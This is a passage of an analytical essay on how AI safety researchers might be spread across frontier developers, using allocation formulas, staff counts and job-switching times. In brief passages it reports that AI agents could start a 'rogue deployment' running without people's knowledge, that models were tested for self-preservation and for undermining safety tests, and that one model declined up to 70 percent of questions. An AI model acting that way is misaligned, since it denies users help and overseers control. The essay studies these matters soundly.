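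If the careless company is clearly ahead, Shlegeris suggests that responsible companies behind it should perhaps prioritize research the leader can adopt over reducing the risks from their own AI. Their models are weaker, and making them safer doesn't reduce the risks from the leader's models.

If several companies are about equally advanced, the staff of a careless one should focus on their own company rather than use their access to powerful AI to produce safety research for everyone. People at the other companies can do that research.

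People would have to know whether their developer was level with its rivals or far behind, and they might not. One reply to the essay points out that developers keep important facts about their models' abilities private, so a company may not be able to tell that a rival is far ahead. A follower that wrongly thought it was level would keep its safety staff working on its own models. The same reply suggests that developers look for ways to prove a lead without revealing how they got it, perhaps combined with enforceable promises to yield.

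How much outside work a leader would use also depends on how careful it is. Shlegeris describes a cautious developer that wants less than a 1 percent chance of its AIs escaping in the first year of deployment, and less than 5 percent even if a model tries fairly hard to get around the safeguards. Such a developer would have good reason to look for useful methods from any source. A reasonable developer in a great rush would want them too, but would have less time to implement them properly. An unreasonable one would accept only measures that took few resources and didn't disrupt anyone's work. So *e* is probably lowest at an unreasonable leader, the kind that most needs outside help.

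For this reason, Shlegeris favors techniques whose complications a single team can handle. He also thinks Anthropic might be a sensible employer, provided it is a good place to do research that others can use, even though an extra person there adds less to its own safeguards.

### Research that has spread

Learning from human feedback may be the most successful example so far of research spreading to other developers. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short clips of a system's behavior, asked which was better, and trained the system to do more of what people preferred (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*). A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these comparisons. OpenAI later used the method to make GPT-3 follow instructions, and Anthropic, Google and most other developers have used some version of it.

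For that paper, *e* eventually came close to 100 percent. But OpenAI didn't make the method a standard part of its language models until January 2022, and companies had a commercial reason to adopt it because it made chatbots much more useful. Some safety researchers think this usefulness did harm by speeding up the race. A method that only makes a model safer may spread much less widely.

Software can spread faster than methods. In 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute released Inspect, a free program for testing any developer's AI models. With Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, a researcher describes a worrying situation in ordinary language, one AI model acts it out with the model under test, and another scores the transcript. Anthropic first tried it on 14 models from several developers. If a researcher's company falls behind, she could give her Petri scenarios to the leader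 almost unchanged, but it would be up to the leader to fix any problems they revealed.

Researchers at rival companies have also agreed publicly that the ability to monitor models' reasoning is worth protecting. In July 2025 about forty people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and several outside groups published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al.). A person or another model can check a reasoning model's written thinking for signs of bad intentions. They argued that this was useful but fragile, because new training methods could make the written reasoning less honest or eliminate it. They recommended that developers measure how well they could monitor their models and consider the results in training and release decisions.

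The paper reported no new experiments, and companies didn't commit to anything by letting their staff sign it. Its advantage was having supporters inside every company that was likely to lead. Its recommendation therefore doesn't have to reach the leading company from outside, but those supporters still have to persuade their managers.

### Companies that test each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025 and published the results that August. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* lists flattery of users, self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and abilities that could undermine safety tests among the things they looked for. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, were at least as well aligned as its own models. It was more concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially their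 responses to attempts at misuse. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, Claude models declined to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often but made more mistakes.

This is good evidence that one company's tests can find problems in another's models, but weaker evidence that such tests would help in a takeoff. OpenAI had released GPT-5 on August 7, so the results were about its previous generation of models by the time they came out. OpenAI also warned against treating the results as an exact comparison, since each company knew its own models much better than the other's.

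The two companies came close to a more formal arrangement in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 gave some of the terms in *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* ("Report: OpenAI and Anthropic in talks to stress-test each other"). The agreement would have been legally binding, and neither company would have kept the other's data. It would have covered models already on sale but not unreleased ones, which would matter most in a fast takeoff.

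*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the deal reached the contract stage before the companies dropped it for unknown reasons. Ehsan suggests one possible reason is that a rival's testers would learn where a model's safeguards break and could use the model's answers to train their own. Another is that a written warning from a rival would increase a company's legal liability if it released the model anyway.

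Fear of liability seems a more plausible reason than fear of copying, which explains little here because any customer could already query the models that the deal covered. Fear of liability could also apply to informal help, because a safety researcher who emails the leader about a flaw in its model creates the same kind of record, which the leader's lawyers may prefer not to receive.

Developers still cooperate in other ways. In mid-September OpenAI said it was working on safety problems with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The three companies also plan to set safety standards through a joint body without government oversight, which they hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. If members had to follow the standards,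 any method included in them would reach the leading developer, as long as it was one of the three. The companies would have to agree on the standards before a takeoff began, because ten weeks would leave very little time to negotiate them.

### Outside evaluators

An evaluator who works with several developers has less to lose from a wrong guess about which will lead than an employee of one does. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models since March 2023. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with OpenAI, Anthropic or both, and the other three, on Chinese models, without the developers' involvement. METR takes no payment for this work. But working with several developers doesn't guarantee access to the leading one. None of the 15 reports is about a Google model, though Google led the ECI twice in that period.

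METR got much more access to the leaders' internal models in early 2026. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission, but couldn't make one that was very hard to shut down.

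METR's staff would have seen the leading company's best model whichever of those four companies was ahead. No employee of one developer had that access to the other three. But any company could have left the project without the public finding out, until it approved the use of its private information. The companies could also remove or anonymize that information. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that weren't central to its conclusions. It also admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions.

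Evaluators, too, can only warn a company that its agents might escape its control, and the company decides what to do about it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) reviewed 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and looked for signs that companies had acted on such warnings. Of the 1,120 separate findings in those reports, 179 met its criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of these, or 86 percent, it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and linked to the finding.

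The value of *e* could be higher or lower than 14 percent. A company can fix a flaw without announcing it or crediting whoever found it, so the true rate of response is probably higher. But these findings were about the companies' own models, and a general method that outsiders developed on another company's model might get less attention.

### How much would reach a leader in a hurry

A leading developer may know about a useful method and still not use it. Research fellows Alan Chan and Sam Manning told Fortune that companies had often failed to deploy safeguards on models they used internally (Gioino 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). If companies skip safeguards now, they may well skip more when each week of delay means losing months of progress.

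Commenters on *Ten people on the inside* give some ordinary reasons why even measures that take little effort could fail. A company may keep its teams apart to protect secrets, so the safety staff would have to ask each team for the information they need. One commenter says poor communication is normal at any fast-moving organization with more than a thousand people, even when nobody intends it. A company that decides people who worry about AI cause trouble might also stop hiring them, and then nobody inside would look for outside work to use.

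The leading developer is more likely to adopt safety measures that also improve its product. One commenter suggests safeguards that also catch attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules, which a company wants to stop anyway. It is harder to decide where to gather evidence of danger. A careless leader might stop its own staff from publishing such evidence, which is a reason to gather it elsewhere, but the leader's managers might not believe results from a different model.

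Secrecy limits what outsiders know about the leader's problems. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's account of the risk from its own models. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing. METR's later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could have helped other developers speed up.

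Anthropic had a reasonable motive for secrecy, since publishing the evidence could have sped up the race. But a safety researcher at OpenAI or Google who wanted to prepare for Anthropic's situation would have had to do it without those details. A follower that still hopes to win may also stop its staff from publishing safety work that would help the leader build better models.

Outsiders also can't easily check whether a leader has adopted their work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that outsiders have no reliable way to judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate. A researcher at a follower could spend the whole takeoff improving a tool without knowing that the leader had stopped using it.

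Methods developed on one company's model may also fail on another's. The leading models are similar enough today that many tests work on all of them, as the 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic showed. This could change if AI researchers at the leader found a new kind of network during the takeoff. The leader's own safety staff would also have to adapt, but they could start immediately.

Nobody has measured *e*, but splitting it into steps gives a rough idea. For a piece of work to reach the leader, the researcher's employer has to let her share it, someone at the leader has to take it up, it has to work on the leader's models, and all this has to happen in time. Suppose the chances are 80, 50, 70 and 60 percent, each assuming that the earlier steps succeed. Then

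*e* = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.17

and the misplacement cost is 83 units out of 100. The four figures are guesses, and none of them is especially gloomy. If she finishes the work well before the takeoff, so that time is no obstacle, *e* rises to 28 percent. If the leader also employs someone who will push for it, raising the chance of adoption from 50 to 80 percent, *e* is about 45 percent.

For most technical work done during a short takeoff, 10 percent seems a better guess than 90. Work published a year or two earlier could reach 50 percent, and a method that also improves the product could go higher. Influence over decisions stays near zero in every case, so people who contribute mainly through their judgment have the most to lose from picking the wrong company.

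### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

If a company that was behind formally teamed up with the leader, its safety staff might get to work on the leader's models without changing jobs. OpenAI promised something like this in its 2018 charter because it was concerned that the last stage of the race to AGI would leave no time for adequate safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

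OpenAI cited the clause again in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), as part of a structure meant to give the company good incentives. Its chief executive left the clause out of *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on April 26, 2026. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, but he doesn't say that OpenAI would stop competing. In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, Desmarais (2026) compared the two documents and also found no mention of stepping aside in the new one.

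Altman's statement doesn't withdraw the charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. The promise therefore seems to be formally still in effect, but OpenAI's current principles give its staff little reason to rely on it in their plans.

Even a firm promise would have large gaps. It covers only a leader that OpenAI considers safety-conscious, so it wouldn't apply to the careless leader in Shlegeris's first scenario, where outside help matters most. It also requires the other project to get close to AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI and Anthropic are level on the ECI, so OpenAI could argue that this hadn't happened. OpenAI's employees would also be voting to help a competitor while holding shares in their own company.

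The two companies would then have to agree on terms. This year they failed to complete a contract for testing models that were already on sale. An agreement to share the leader's internal models would be much harder, and in a fast takeoff they might have only a few weeks to reach it.

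## Spreading safety researchers across developers

Each researcher can work at only one company at a time, but several hundred researchers can hedge against a wrong prediction by spreading out across every company that might lead. The right number at each company depends on its chance of leading and on how much more a large team achieves than a small one.

### The allocation problem

Suppose someone could place *N* safety researchers wherever they liked. Developer *i* has a chance *p*ᵢ of leading when a takeoff begins, and *n*ᵢ researchers there would do work worth *v*(*n*ᵢ) if it did. The aim is to make

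Σ *p*ᵢ · *v*(*n*ᵢ)

as large as possible, with all the *n*ᵢ adding up to *N*. This counts only people at the leader, which is a little harsh because other developers' staff can export some of their research.

The table gives the best way to place 300 researchers among four developers, A to D.

| How value grows with team size | A (40%) | B (30%) | C (20%) | D (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the number of people | 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
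| As the square root | 160 | 90 | 40 | 10 |
| As the logarithm | 120 | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Nothing below 100 people, nothing extra above | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

To see where the middle two rows come from, imagine moving one researcher from A to B. The plan loses what the last person at A was adding, multiplied by 40 percent, and gains what one more person would add at B, multiplied by 30 percent. If the gain is larger, the plan wasn't the best one. At the best plan no such move helps, so

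*p*ᵢ · *v*′(*n*ᵢ) is the same at every developer that has staff,

where *v*′(*n*) is the value of one more person in a team of *n*.

For the logarithm, *v*′(*n*) is 1/*n*. The rule makes *p*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ the same for every developer, so each gets staff in proportion to its chances. For the square root, *v*′(*n*) is 1/(2√*n*), and staff numbers are proportional to the squares of the chances. The squares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 are in the ratio 16 : 9 : 4 : 1, which divides 300 people into 160, 90, 40 and 10.

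If value is proportional to headcount, each additional researcher at a developer adds the same amount. A researcher at A is then worth more than one at B however crowded A gets, so everyone should go to A. If a team instead needs 100 people to achieve anything, moving one person at a time usually changes nothing. The planner has to work out how many full teams she can staff and assign them to the developers most likely to lead. With three teams, there is a 90 percent chance that one will be at the leading developer.

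Spreading researchers out makes sense because of diminishing returns, meaning that each additional researcher at a developer adds less than the one before. The faster returns diminish, the more even the best plan is. If value grew as *n* to the power 0.8, which is close to proportional, A would get about 236 of the 300 people and D would get nobody.

The shape of *v* also determines how many researchers should move when the forecast changes. Suppose A and B swap places, so that B has a 40 percent chance and A has 30 percent. All 300 researchers should change employer if value is proportional to headcount, but only 30 should if it grows as the logarithm of headcount. Forecasters have a poor record of picking the leader a year ahead, so a plan that moves everybody whenever the odds change would be hard to follow.

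A poor allocation also loses less when returns diminish smoothly than when there is a threshold. If the square root is correct, the 120/90/60/30 plan achieves 98 percent of the best possible value, placing 75 people at each developer achieves 91 percent, and sending everyone to A achieves 73 percent. If a team instead needs 100 people to succeed, the 120/90/60/30 plan has a 40 percent chance of success, compared with 90 percent for the best plan, because only A's team is large enough.

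### Anthropic or Google DeepMind

In *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic* (2024), Mark Xu, a researcher at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, argued that safety researchers were poorly distributed across developers. He thought Google DeepMind could plausibly build the smartest models because it had many talented people and owned a lot of computers. Anthropic, by contrast, rented its computing power, so it might be in trouble if a supplier such as Amazon started its own competing developer and stopped renting to it.

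Xu attributed the imbalance to Anthropic's stronger safety culture, which would make it a more pleasant place to work for most safety researchers and draw more of them there than was best. He had heard that many joined Anthropic without considering Google DeepMind. He thought location was no longer a good excuse, since Google DeepMind had recently started a safety team in the San Francisco Bay Area.

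Two years later, the worry about rented computers looks less serious, since Anthropic has led the ECI for far longer than Google despite renting. But Metaculus forecasters still consider Google's parent most likely to develop AGI first, so Xu's view of the odds remains defensible.

Most replies to Xu were about what a researcher could achieve at each company. One commenter suggested that strong researchers are more productive together because they learn from one another and get better feedback. Returns might then increase with team size, at least at first, and dividing the group would waste some of its ability. The commenter also guessed that Anthropic gave its safety teams more computing power per researcher.

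The formula can include an advantage like this. Suppose a researcher would get 1.5 times as much done at Anthropic as at Google DeepMind, and the companies are equally likely to lead. Anthropic should then get 60 of every 100 researchers if value grows as the logarithm, and 69 if it grows as the square root. The remaining 40 or 31 should still go to Google DeepMind.

Xu and this commenter also disagreed about whether safety researchers are valuable mainly for their own research. Xu expected politics and bureaucracy to slow people down at Google DeepMind, but he thought this mattered most if their value came mainly from their research, which he considered possible but not very plausible. The commenter thought research productivity probably mattered most, and added that Anthropic might be the better choice even for someone who mainly wanted influence, because a smaller organization is easier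 to change.

Another commenter had spent tens of hours trying to understand and influence the culture of both companies. This person thought DeepMind was "too intractably far gone", while Anthropic's safety culture was not yet good enough but might improve until it was "the one actually good scaling lab" (frontier developer). To be convinced that this had happened, the commenter would want Anthropic to explain publicly why the risk of extinction is a hard problem, and to have explicit plans to argue, in at least some circumstances, for governments to shut down AI development worldwide for 20 years or more.

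The commenter found it hard to say why having one good developer would help. In a fast takeoff, it would help mainly if that developer led or the leader copied it. With the odds in the table, one excellent safety effort at A has a 40 percent chance of being at the leading developer, while three mediocre efforts at A, B and C have a 90 percent chance that one of them is. The excellent effort is the better choice only if it is worth more than 2.25 times as much as a mediocre one. That could easily be true if only an excellent developer would agree to stop.

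Other commenters thought people underestimated Google DeepMind. One noted that its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had supported an international research project modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and that its governance team had written about cooperation between countries. The same commenter conceded that Google would have the final say. Two members of Google DeepMind's safety staff agreed with Xu and encouraged readers to apply, though they had an obvious interest in recruiting.

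When Carlsmith joined Anthropic, he thought the concentration of safety researchers there was a real drawback, because people who all work together may come to think alike and hesitate to criticize their employer in public. He also thought that some of them would be more useful elsewhere, and that the field would suffer badly if something went wrong at that one company. He joined anyway because the particular job suited him, and he saw some benefit in having many colleagues who shared his concerns.

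His choice is consistent with the formula, which treats researchers as interchangeable. A person who would be three times as useful in one job as in any other should usually take it, even at a crowded company. But many people can believe this about themselves, and Anthropic still ends up with too many researchers.

### Weak links and layers

Someone replying to Xu asked whether safety at a company is more like an O-ring or Swiss cheese. O-rings are rubber seals, and the failure of one destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, although nearly everything else worked. In the Swiss cheese picture, each safety measure is a slice with holes in it, and harm gets through only where the holes in all the slices line up.

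These pictures imply opposite shapes for *v*. Suppose a developer has four safety jobs: protecting the model from theft, testing it, monitoring its agents and deciding when to stop. In the O-ring picture, the developer is safe only if all four go right. A job with a good team always goes right, and one without a team goes right half the time. In the Swiss cheese picture, each team catches half of the dangers that get past the others.

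| Jobs with a good team | O-ring: chance that all goes right | Swiss cheese: dangers caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 0% |
| 1 | 13% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 3 | 50% | 88% |
| 4 | 100% | 94% |

The fourth team adds 50 percentage points in the O-ring version and 6 in the Swiss cheese version. In the O-ring version, sending all four teams to A has an expected value of 42 percent, compared with 17.5 percent for sending two each to A and B. The equal split is better in the Swiss cheese version, where it has an expected value of 52.5 percent and sending all four to A has 37.5 percent.

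Safety work probably has some of each. Security is close to an O-ring, because a thief needs only one way in. Monitoring works more like layers, since a second check can catch what the first missed. The person who drew the distinction added that someone who accepts the O-ring version might be less keen to work at any frontier developer, presumably because one researcher can't fix every weak link.

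A whole company can also be the weak link. In a slow takeoff, even a trailing company could cause a catastrophe, so the odds of leading matter much less, and the company with the fewest safety staff may need people the most. This is a reason to spread researchers across companies, even though weak links within a company are a reason to concentrate them.

### Ten people at every developer

Shlegeris thinks the first few worried employees at a developer matter most. He argued in *Ten people on the inside* that every major developer should have at least some, because ten are far better than none. He usually advises against leaving a company with very few safety researchers, though his advice depends on the person's skills. He doesn't extend this advice to Anthropic, which already has many.

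The square-root plan gives exactly ten people to the developer least likely to lead. Even someone who thinks value is proportional to headcount would lose little by moving ten people from A to each of the other three developers. The expected number of researchers at the leader would fall from 120 to 114, a loss of 5 percent. If Shlegeris is right about the first ten people, the gain would be much larger than that loss.

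But ten may be too few. One critic thought that ten randomly chosen safety researchers probably wouldn't accomplish much, although a very well-selected ten might. Shlegeris's collaborator Ryan Greenblatt, whose ideas helped shape the essay, has also argued for using small budgets, but one reply doubted that even a small budget was realistic. OpenAI had promised its "superalignment" team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by 2023, but didn't deliver it. Developers' computing power has grown so much since then that the 3 percent Shlegeris sometimes imagines for his ten people would probably be more than OpenAI promised.

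The researchers also have to be willing to stay. Shlegeris has talked to many people who left AI companies over a lack of caution, and found that most did so because the work was very unpleasant and they expected to do better research elsewhere. If careless companies are unpleasant for safety researchers, those companies will lose the people who, according to the formula, are most important to keep there.

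### Bengio's call to leave

On October 8, 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded researchers to leave all frontier developers. He wants every *n*ᵢ in the formula to be zero. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he accepted that there were real reasons to stay, above all insiders' access to information and resources. But he thought the companies' safety efforts weren't slowing the race enough, partly because they could conflict with the main goal of releasing the next model.

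Bengio could also point people to LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. The formula can include outside organizations as one more place to send people, with their own value function, and the rule about equal marginal values still applies. Everyone should leave the developers only if one more person outside is worth more than even the first person at each developer, or if safety staff do harm by helping companies release dangerous models sooner.

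Some safety researchers have already left AI developers. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September was unusual because important staff who stayed publicly endorsed the view that AI developers may be racing toward catastrophe, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Two days after that report, Benton (2026) explained in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* why he had moved to the evaluator METR. He doubted that governments would restrain AI while nobody outside the companies could see what was happening at the frontier, where a company could lose control of its systems without the public finding out.

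A move like Benton's can also be a way to hedge. Suppose METR has access to developers whose combined chance of leading is 90 percent. One of its evaluators would do more good on average than an employee of a developer with a 40 percent chance, provided she could achieve at least 45 percent as much at whichever developer led as the employee could if his own developer led. She probably couldn't do that if her value came from taking part in decisions, but she might if it came from finding evidence of danger.

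Xu had also thought the choice between a developer and an outside organization mattered more than the one between Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He warned that after a disaster short of extinction, the public might see anyone who had worked at a developer as corrupted, much as climate activists might see an oil company's former staff. A member of Google DeepMind's safety team replied by naming three people who had left developers for respected safety jobs, including METR's founder, Beth Barnes. Xu answered that he was worried about future attitudes, so these examples don't resolve his concern.

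Three weeks after Bengio's letter, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, attacked the general idea that safety-minded people should quit. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) calls this idea "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA). He supports a global pause but wants a backup plan in case there isn't one. Under that plan, the most careful companies would stay as far ahead as possible, stop just before building superintelligence, and use their lead to work on safety with very advanced AI. They would need the best possible safety teams, and people who quit would weaken those teams.

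The formula takes each developer's chance of leading as fixed, but Alexander's plan assumes that people can influence it. If two careful companies have a joint lead of two months, he would put the strongest safety teams there and try to keep those companies in front. If safety researchers improve the products of the companies they join, they may raise those companies' chances of leading, which is an argument for concentrating them at careful developers and staying away from careless ones.

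The replies to Alexander disputed both his plan and his description of the alternative. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin objected that the backup plan was in practice the same as that of people who simply want to win the race, since both groups think they are the good guys and should therefore accelerate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thought that resigning publicly clearly raises the alarm, and that a reasonable amount of it would probably help even the backup plan. He agreed that the world as a whole should both seek a pause and prepare for failing to get one, but he didn't think every person or group had to do both.

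A developer has options between staying in the race and quitting. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a company that stops improving its models' abilities and moves the staff to safety and product work, then resumes if nobody follows its example. This would give the developer many more safety staff, where quitting would leave it with none, but it would also lower its chance of leading.

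The most direct argument against a boycott came in late November, in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (Halberstadt, 2026). Halberstadt argued that an equally talented person who didn't care about extinction would take any job a safety researcher refused, and would concentrate on whatever helped get the current model released. If Halberstadt is right, a researcher who takes the job contributes only the safety value that her replacement wouldn't have produced. If the replacement would have produced 70 percent as much as she does, she adds the other 30 percent.

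A commenter pointed out that this could just as well be a reason to refuse. If companies can easily fill their safety jobs, people who worry about extinction are free to work at METR or the advocacy group Encode, which need staff who share that concern and probably do more good per person. The commenter also doubted that the jobs are easy to fill, because developers sometimes leave them open or hire noticeably weaker candidates. Halberstadt agreed that people with good safety jobs outside the companies should keep them. He had mainly been thinking of people like himself, whose alternative was ordinary software engineering.

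Bengio's advice therefore makes more sense for some people than for others. A researcher gives up little by leaving if she could move to a good outside job and her employer already has a large safety team. She gives up much more if she is one of the last few safety researchers at a careless developer, especially if the company wouldn't replace her.

### Where safety researchers work now

No developer publishes a usable count of its safety researchers. In March 2026, Olson (2026) made what she called a rough estimate of the companies' staffing in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent of their more than 11,000 employees. About 200 were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves about 170 at Anthropic and Google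 DeepMind together.

The next table compares that count with what the formula recommends for the same 373 people under two sets of odds. The first set, from the example with three job offers, gives Anthropic and OpenAI 40 percent each and Google DeepMind 20 percent. The second comes from Metaculus's mid-2026 forecasts of who will develop AGI first, counting only these three companies.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic and Google DeepMind | xAI |
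|---|---|---|---|
| Olson's count | about 200 | about 170 | 2 or 3 |
| 40/40/20 odds, logarithm | 149 | 224 | 0 |
| 40/40/20 odds, square root | 166 | 207 | 0 |
| Metaculus odds, logarithm | 99 | 274 | 0 |
| Metaculus odds, square root | 77 | 296 | 0 |

In every row, OpenAI has more safety staff than the formula recommends. This is surprising, because people usually complain that Anthropic has too many. The most likely explanation is that the count covers different kinds of work at different companies. Mentat objected that nobody had defined what the count measured. Some of OpenAI's 200 may work on everyday harms to users, which matter but have little to do with a takeoff.

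Counting only full-time technical safety researchers reverses the order. Research agendas and published papers suggest that OpenAI had about 15 in 2025 and Google DeepMind about 30. Both figures are probably too low, since outsiders can't see staff who don't publish. Job advertisements don't help much because, as Epoch AI notes, they show which jobs a company wants to fill, not how many people it has, and one listing could lead to ten hires or none.

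Olson's figures are also nine months old and predate OpenAI's July reorganization. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*, reported that several former OpenAI employees had already moved to Anthropic. Fortune (2025) had described OpenAI employees being drawn to Anthropic a year earlier. Jan Leike, for example, left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 after criticizing OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety.

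Xu's complaint can't be checked without separate staff numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and even then the answer would depend on each developer's odds of leading. If staff numbers should be proportional to the chance of leading, the 40/40/20 odds would give Anthropic 113 of the 170 people and Google DeepMind 57. The Metaculus odds would give Anthropic 75 and Google DeepMind 95.

The missing numbers could change which of her three job offers the monitoring specialist should take. Suppose 130 of the 170 work at Anthropic and 40 at Google DeepMind, and she accepts the 40/40/20 odds. If value grows as the logarithm of the number of safety staff, she would add most at Google DeepMind, although it is half as likely to lead as either of the others. If value grows as the square root, she would add slightly more at Anthropic. OpenAI comes last in both cases, but that could change if only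 50 of its 200 safety staff do work like hers.

xAI is the clearest case of a developer with too few people to matter, yet even there the answer depends on *v*. Give xAI a 3 percent chance of leading and three safety researchers, and OpenAI a 40 percent chance and 200. With the logarithm, one more person is worth five times as much at xAI. With the square root, that person is worth only about 60 percent as much there as at OpenAI.

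### Who could arrange a spread

If returns diminish smoothly, researchers don't strictly need anyone to coordinate them. Each could look up how many safety researchers every developer already has and join the one where another would add the most. In the first example, which uses the square root, researchers choosing one at a time this way would end up split 160, 90, 40 and 10 across the four developers.

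This works only if researchers know the staff numbers, roughly agree on the odds and care about the total more than about their own pay or comfort. None of these is true now. If each researcher joins the likeliest leader without considering what the others do, all 300 end up at A. Companies could easily improve the situation by publishing comparable staff counts, which wouldn't reveal anything about their models.

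Individual choice fails completely when a safety team needs a minimum number of people to achieve anything. If that number is 100, the first 99 people to join C add nothing unless more follow, so they would have to move together or trust that others would join. A developer can solve this by opening a whole new team, as Google DeepMind did in the Bay Area. Outsiders can help by introducing groups of candidates, but they can't make a company create the jobs.

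Funders have some influence over where safety researchers work, though they mostly pay for work outside the companies. *The Siren Song of the Inside Game* (Douglas, 2026) argues that the field's institutions already pull people too strongly toward the developers. Coefficient Giving, by far the largest funder of AI safety, once gave OpenAI a very large grant in return for a board seat and has never directly funded campaigns for a pause. Its chief executive and Carlsmith, who had led one of its research teams, both left for Anthropic.

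Training programs may have more influence because they reach people before they have an employer. Douglas has the impression that fellows compete hardest for mentors who work at frontier developers. He has also heard of people applying to safety fellowships mainly because they expect a quick route to a job at one of these companies. A program could change this by recruiting more mentors from Google DeepMind, outside evaluators and other places with few safety staff, but it would also have to persuade fellows to work with them. That may be difficult if the most admired researchers all work at one company.

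Career advisers, such as the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, talk to many candidates and aren't recruiting for a single employer. They could ask in confidence for rough numbers from each developer's safety staff, then tell candidates where one more person would help most. An adviser could also warn someone who wants to join Anthropic that dozens of similar people have just made the same choice.

All of these groups may soon have a stronger reason not to send people elsewhere. Douglas expects a wave of new funding from Anthropic employees and the OpenAI Foundation to pull the field closer to the developers. Even without pressure from donors, a training program that depends on gifts from Anthropic staff might hesitate to tell its best graduates that Anthropic has enough safety researchers. Funders with no shares in any developer are better placed to pay for that advice, but they can't match the developers'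 salaries.

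## Moving to the leader once it is known

A group of safety researchers can hedge by working at different companies, but one researcher can hedge only by changing jobs. The monitoring specialist could accept one of her three offers now, then move if it became clear that another company would lead. Like a financial option, her freedom to move lets her act later without obliging her to, but it is worth nothing if it expires before she can use it.

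A safety researcher's switching time runs from the day she decides to move until she is useful at the new developer. The warning time runs from the day the leader becomes clear until the important decisions are over. If the warning time is eight months and switching takes six, she gets two months of useful work at the leader. If switching takes nine, she arrives too late and has also lost most of a year's work.

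### A twelve-month move

Suppose she needs two months to get a job at the new company, six to get through a notice period or a ban on working for competitors, and four to learn the new systems and earn enough trust for managers to listen to her. Under these assumptions, the whole process takes a year.

Since GPT-4, the median model to reach first place on the ECI has stayed there for about seven weeks. The ten company leads that had ended by early September 2026 lasted a median of twelve weeks, and the longest lasted 352 days. Someone who started moving to each new leader the day it took the lead, and needed a year to switch, would have arrived after the lead had ended in all ten cases.

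The company might have regained first place by then. The next table shows how often the company was in first place on arrival if each move started on the first day of a lead on the ECI.

| Switching time | Moves old enough to check | Company in front on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10 | 4 |
| 6 months | 9 | 5 |
| 12 months | 8 | 2 |

Ten of the eleven successes were moves to OpenAI, so they worked mainly because OpenAI has usually led. The three-month moves did slightly worse than the six-month ones, probably by chance, since the sample is small. One six-month move, to OpenAI in December 2025, failed by two days.

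A fast takeoff would leave even less time. If it lasted three months, she would become useful only on its last day, even if she decided to move nine months before it began. If the leader hired her and her old employer released her immediately, she would still need four months to learn the work, which is longer than the takeoff.

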